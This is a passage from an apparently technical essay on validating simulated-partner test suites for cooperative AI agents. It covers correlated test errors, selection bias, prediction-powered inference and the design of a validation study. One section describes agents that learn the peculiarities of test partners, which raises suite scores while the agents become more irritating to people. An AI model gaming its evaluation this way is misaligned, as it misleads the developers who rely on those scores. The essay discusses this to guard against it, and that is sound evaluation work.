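The tests can also share errors because the same people build them. A team that thinks plates are important is likely to give biased partners preferences about plates and to write unit tests about them. If the team doesn't think of people who rearrange the counters, both tests will omit them. Having separate teams build the tests without seeing each other's work should reduce the overlap, though teams with the same training and reading may still have similar ideas.

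Before involving people, researchers can plant faults to look for the tests' blind spots. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues did this with simulated users. When they instructed some of these users to approve broken work, those users got higher combined scores from the older evaluation methods than unmodified ones did. Developers could similarly take a good Overcooked agent, make it refuse to give way or ignore food left on counters, and record which tests detect the fault. If all four miss the same planted fault, their errors aren't independent. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because developers can plant only the faults they have thought of.

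### Training and selecting on the suite

Even a sound suite becomes less accurate as developers use it to make decisions. In the mildest case, a team trains many agents and keeps the one with the highest score. If suite scores and human results both follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.65, the best of 100 agents will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average on the suite, but its expected human result is only $0.65\times2.5\approx1.6$ standard deviations above the average. The team has probably still chosen a better agent than a random pick, but the agent's suite score overstates how good it is.

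The suite is also worse at ranking the finalists than at ranking all agents. If its scores correlate with human results at 0.83 across all agents, the correlation within the top tenth by suite score is about 0.52, because these agents' suite scores are much closer together. A validation study that includes many weak agents can therefore make a suite look more useful for choosing among finalists than it is.

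Repeated attempts weaken a gate in a similar way. If a bad agent has a 0.8 per cent chance of passing all four tests, and a team tries 100 modified versions, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.992^{100}$, or about 55 per cent. This assumes that the versions pass or fail independently, which overstates the risk when the changes are small, but a single pass is still enough to let a bad agent through.

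Training directly with the test partners is more damaging, because an agent can learn their peculiarities. If a partner always gives way after two blocked moves, for example, the agent would learn to keep pushing. Its suite score would rise while people found it more irritating, so the correlation between suite scores and human ratings could fall or even become negative.

Hidden partners and limited runs, as in the Hanabi challenge, guard against this, but luck still affects the scores. With the maximum standard error of 0.4 points calculated earlier, the top scorer among 100 equally good agents would appear about one point better than it is. A final run with a second hidden set of partners, which nobody used for selection, would correct this overestimate.

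Replacing the partners regularly helps only if the new ones are really different, so each new set needs new training procedures, recordings or designers, not just new random seeds. Changing the partners also makes it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's. The organisers can link the two scales by testing several older agents with both sets of partners.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few human ones

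A team doesn't have to choose between a suite and a human study. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a small sample of human results with a much larger number of simulated ones. Suppose that people try an agent on $n$ randomly chosen tasks with results $Y_i$, that the simulated result on each of those tasks is $f_i$, and that simulated users also try $N$ other tasks from the same population, with results $\tilde f_j$. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate of the average human result as

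$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i\right).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how far the simulated results move the estimate. Suppose an agent succeeds with people on 62 per cent of 100 tasks. With simulated users, it succeeds on 76 per cent of the same tasks and on 78 per cent of 2,000 others. The 100 tasks were apparently a little harder than average, so with $\lambda=1$ the estimate becomes $62+(78-76)=64$ per cent. The simulated success rate on the 100 tasks is 14 points too high, but this error appears in both simulated averages, so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

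With a good choice of $\lambda$ and many simulated runs, the number of human results needed for a given precision falls to about $1-c^2$ of the original number, where $c$ is the correlation between human and simulated results on the same tasks. The last column of this table applies the rule to the earlier example of a human study that needed 250 games with each agent:

| Correlation $c$ | What 100 human results are worth | Human results needed instead of 250 |
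|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 228 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 188 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 90 |

A human sample therefore gives the precision of one about 2.8 times its size when the correlation is 0.8, but only 1.1 times when it is 0.3. A poor simulation adds little precision, but it needn't make the estimate worse, because $\lambda$ can shrink towards zero. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) report in *PPI++* that tuning $\lambda$ this way is essentially never worse than using the human results alone.

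When comparing two agents, the relevant correlation is between the human and simulated *differences* on each task. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied this with machine-translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. When they relied on one language-model metric alone, their 95 per cent intervals contained the true difference only about 30 per cent of the time. Intervals that combined the metric with human scores contained it close to 95 per cent of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. They also recommend giving both systems the same inputs, which was more efficient in nearly all their comparisons.

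The simulated differences between the agents can be uninformative even if the simulation predicts each agent's results well. If it correctly identifies the hard tasks, on which both agents tend to fail, its results would correlate with human results for each agent, but they might not show which agent does better on a given task.

The method also requires each human run to have a simulated counterpart. In customer service, the two can share a task. In Overcooked, every game in a kitchen starts the same way, so a single proxy's scores can't predict whether the next participant will be skilled or slow. They might rank agents well across many methods and still not correlate with the differences between people's games. Researchers could use several kitchens and starting positions, or build a proxy to resemble each participant. *PRISM-X* (2026) did something similar with chatbots, giving simulated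 users the profiles of actual participants and having both groups talk to the same four models and rank them.

Correlations as high as 0.8 may be rare for single conversations or games. SimulatorArena's correlation of 0.77 in tutoring was between averages over groups of conversations, and averaging removes much of the variation between individual ones. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can't cut the required human data by more than half, whatever correction method is used. The proof is about judges, so it might not apply to simulated partners, but it is a reason not to plan on a larger reduction without evidence.

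The correction holds only for the population and the agent in the human sample. If the participants are young Americans, many simulated runs will make the estimate more precise, but only for young Americans. Testing a new agent requires a new human sample. A simulation may also need different corrections for different groups, and *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes versions of the method that set the weight separately for each group.

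Gao and colleagues found that the usual significance test can produce too many false differences when there are few human scores, and they suggest a permutation test instead. The rule that 100 human results can replace 278 is therefore not a reason to use only ten.

### What a validation study would need

Existing comparisons include too few methods to show how well a combined suite works. If a study of 50 methods found a rank correlation of 0.8 between the suite's results and results with people, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.88. With one agent per method and 145 games per agent, as in Wang and colleagues' study, it would need 7,250 games. At $1.83 per game, payments to participants would total about $13,000 for one kitchen. Training 50 kinds of agent would take more effort, but several laboratories could contribute agents they already have.

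The agents should range from mediocre to excellent. If too many are hopeless, any test could sort them. Some should be agents that the suite rejected, and others should have deliberately planted faults. At least a few should score high but behave inconsiderately, such as by always making the partner step aside.

Before recruiting participants, the researchers should publish every test's result for every agent, the rule for combining the results, and the predicted human scores and order. They should also name the measure of agreement and the result that would count against the suite. Equal weights are a sensible starting point because the researchers don't have to fit them, so all 50 methods can test the combination. If they fit weights to human results, they should check them on methods they didn't use for fitting, not just on new agents from the same methods.

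The study should compare the suite of tests with its best single test as well as with human evaluation. It should also measure how well two random halves of the participants agree, as a benchmark for the suite. Participants should rate the agents after each game, and some should return for several sessions, so that the researchers can see whether the suite predicts changes in behaviour.

Researchers could use recordings of the human games to check more directly whether the errors are independent. People who did not build the suite, and who had not seen its results, could list, say, 100 different failures that participants ran into. The researchers would then check which of the four tests had flagged each failure. If each test missed 30 failures and the misses were independent, about one failure should escape all four. If ten escaped, the 95 per cent interval for the share that the suite misses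 would be roughly 5 to 18 per cent, and the assumption of independence would clearly be wrong.

Researchers should repeat the comparison with a population that was not used to build the suite. They might build the proxies and set the weights with players in one country, then predict results in another, or build with students and predict results for older people who have never played a video game. *Lost in Simulation* found differences between dialects, which is a reason to do this in customer service too. If the suite works only for the first population, its makers can still use it there.

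The last part of the study has to wait until developers have used the suite for a while, because agents made before its release can't show what happens when teams train to do well on it. After a year, the researchers could take the highest-scoring new agents and a random selection of the others, and test both groups with people. If the high scorers do no better, the suite is no longer useful for choosing agents, however well it did in the original study.
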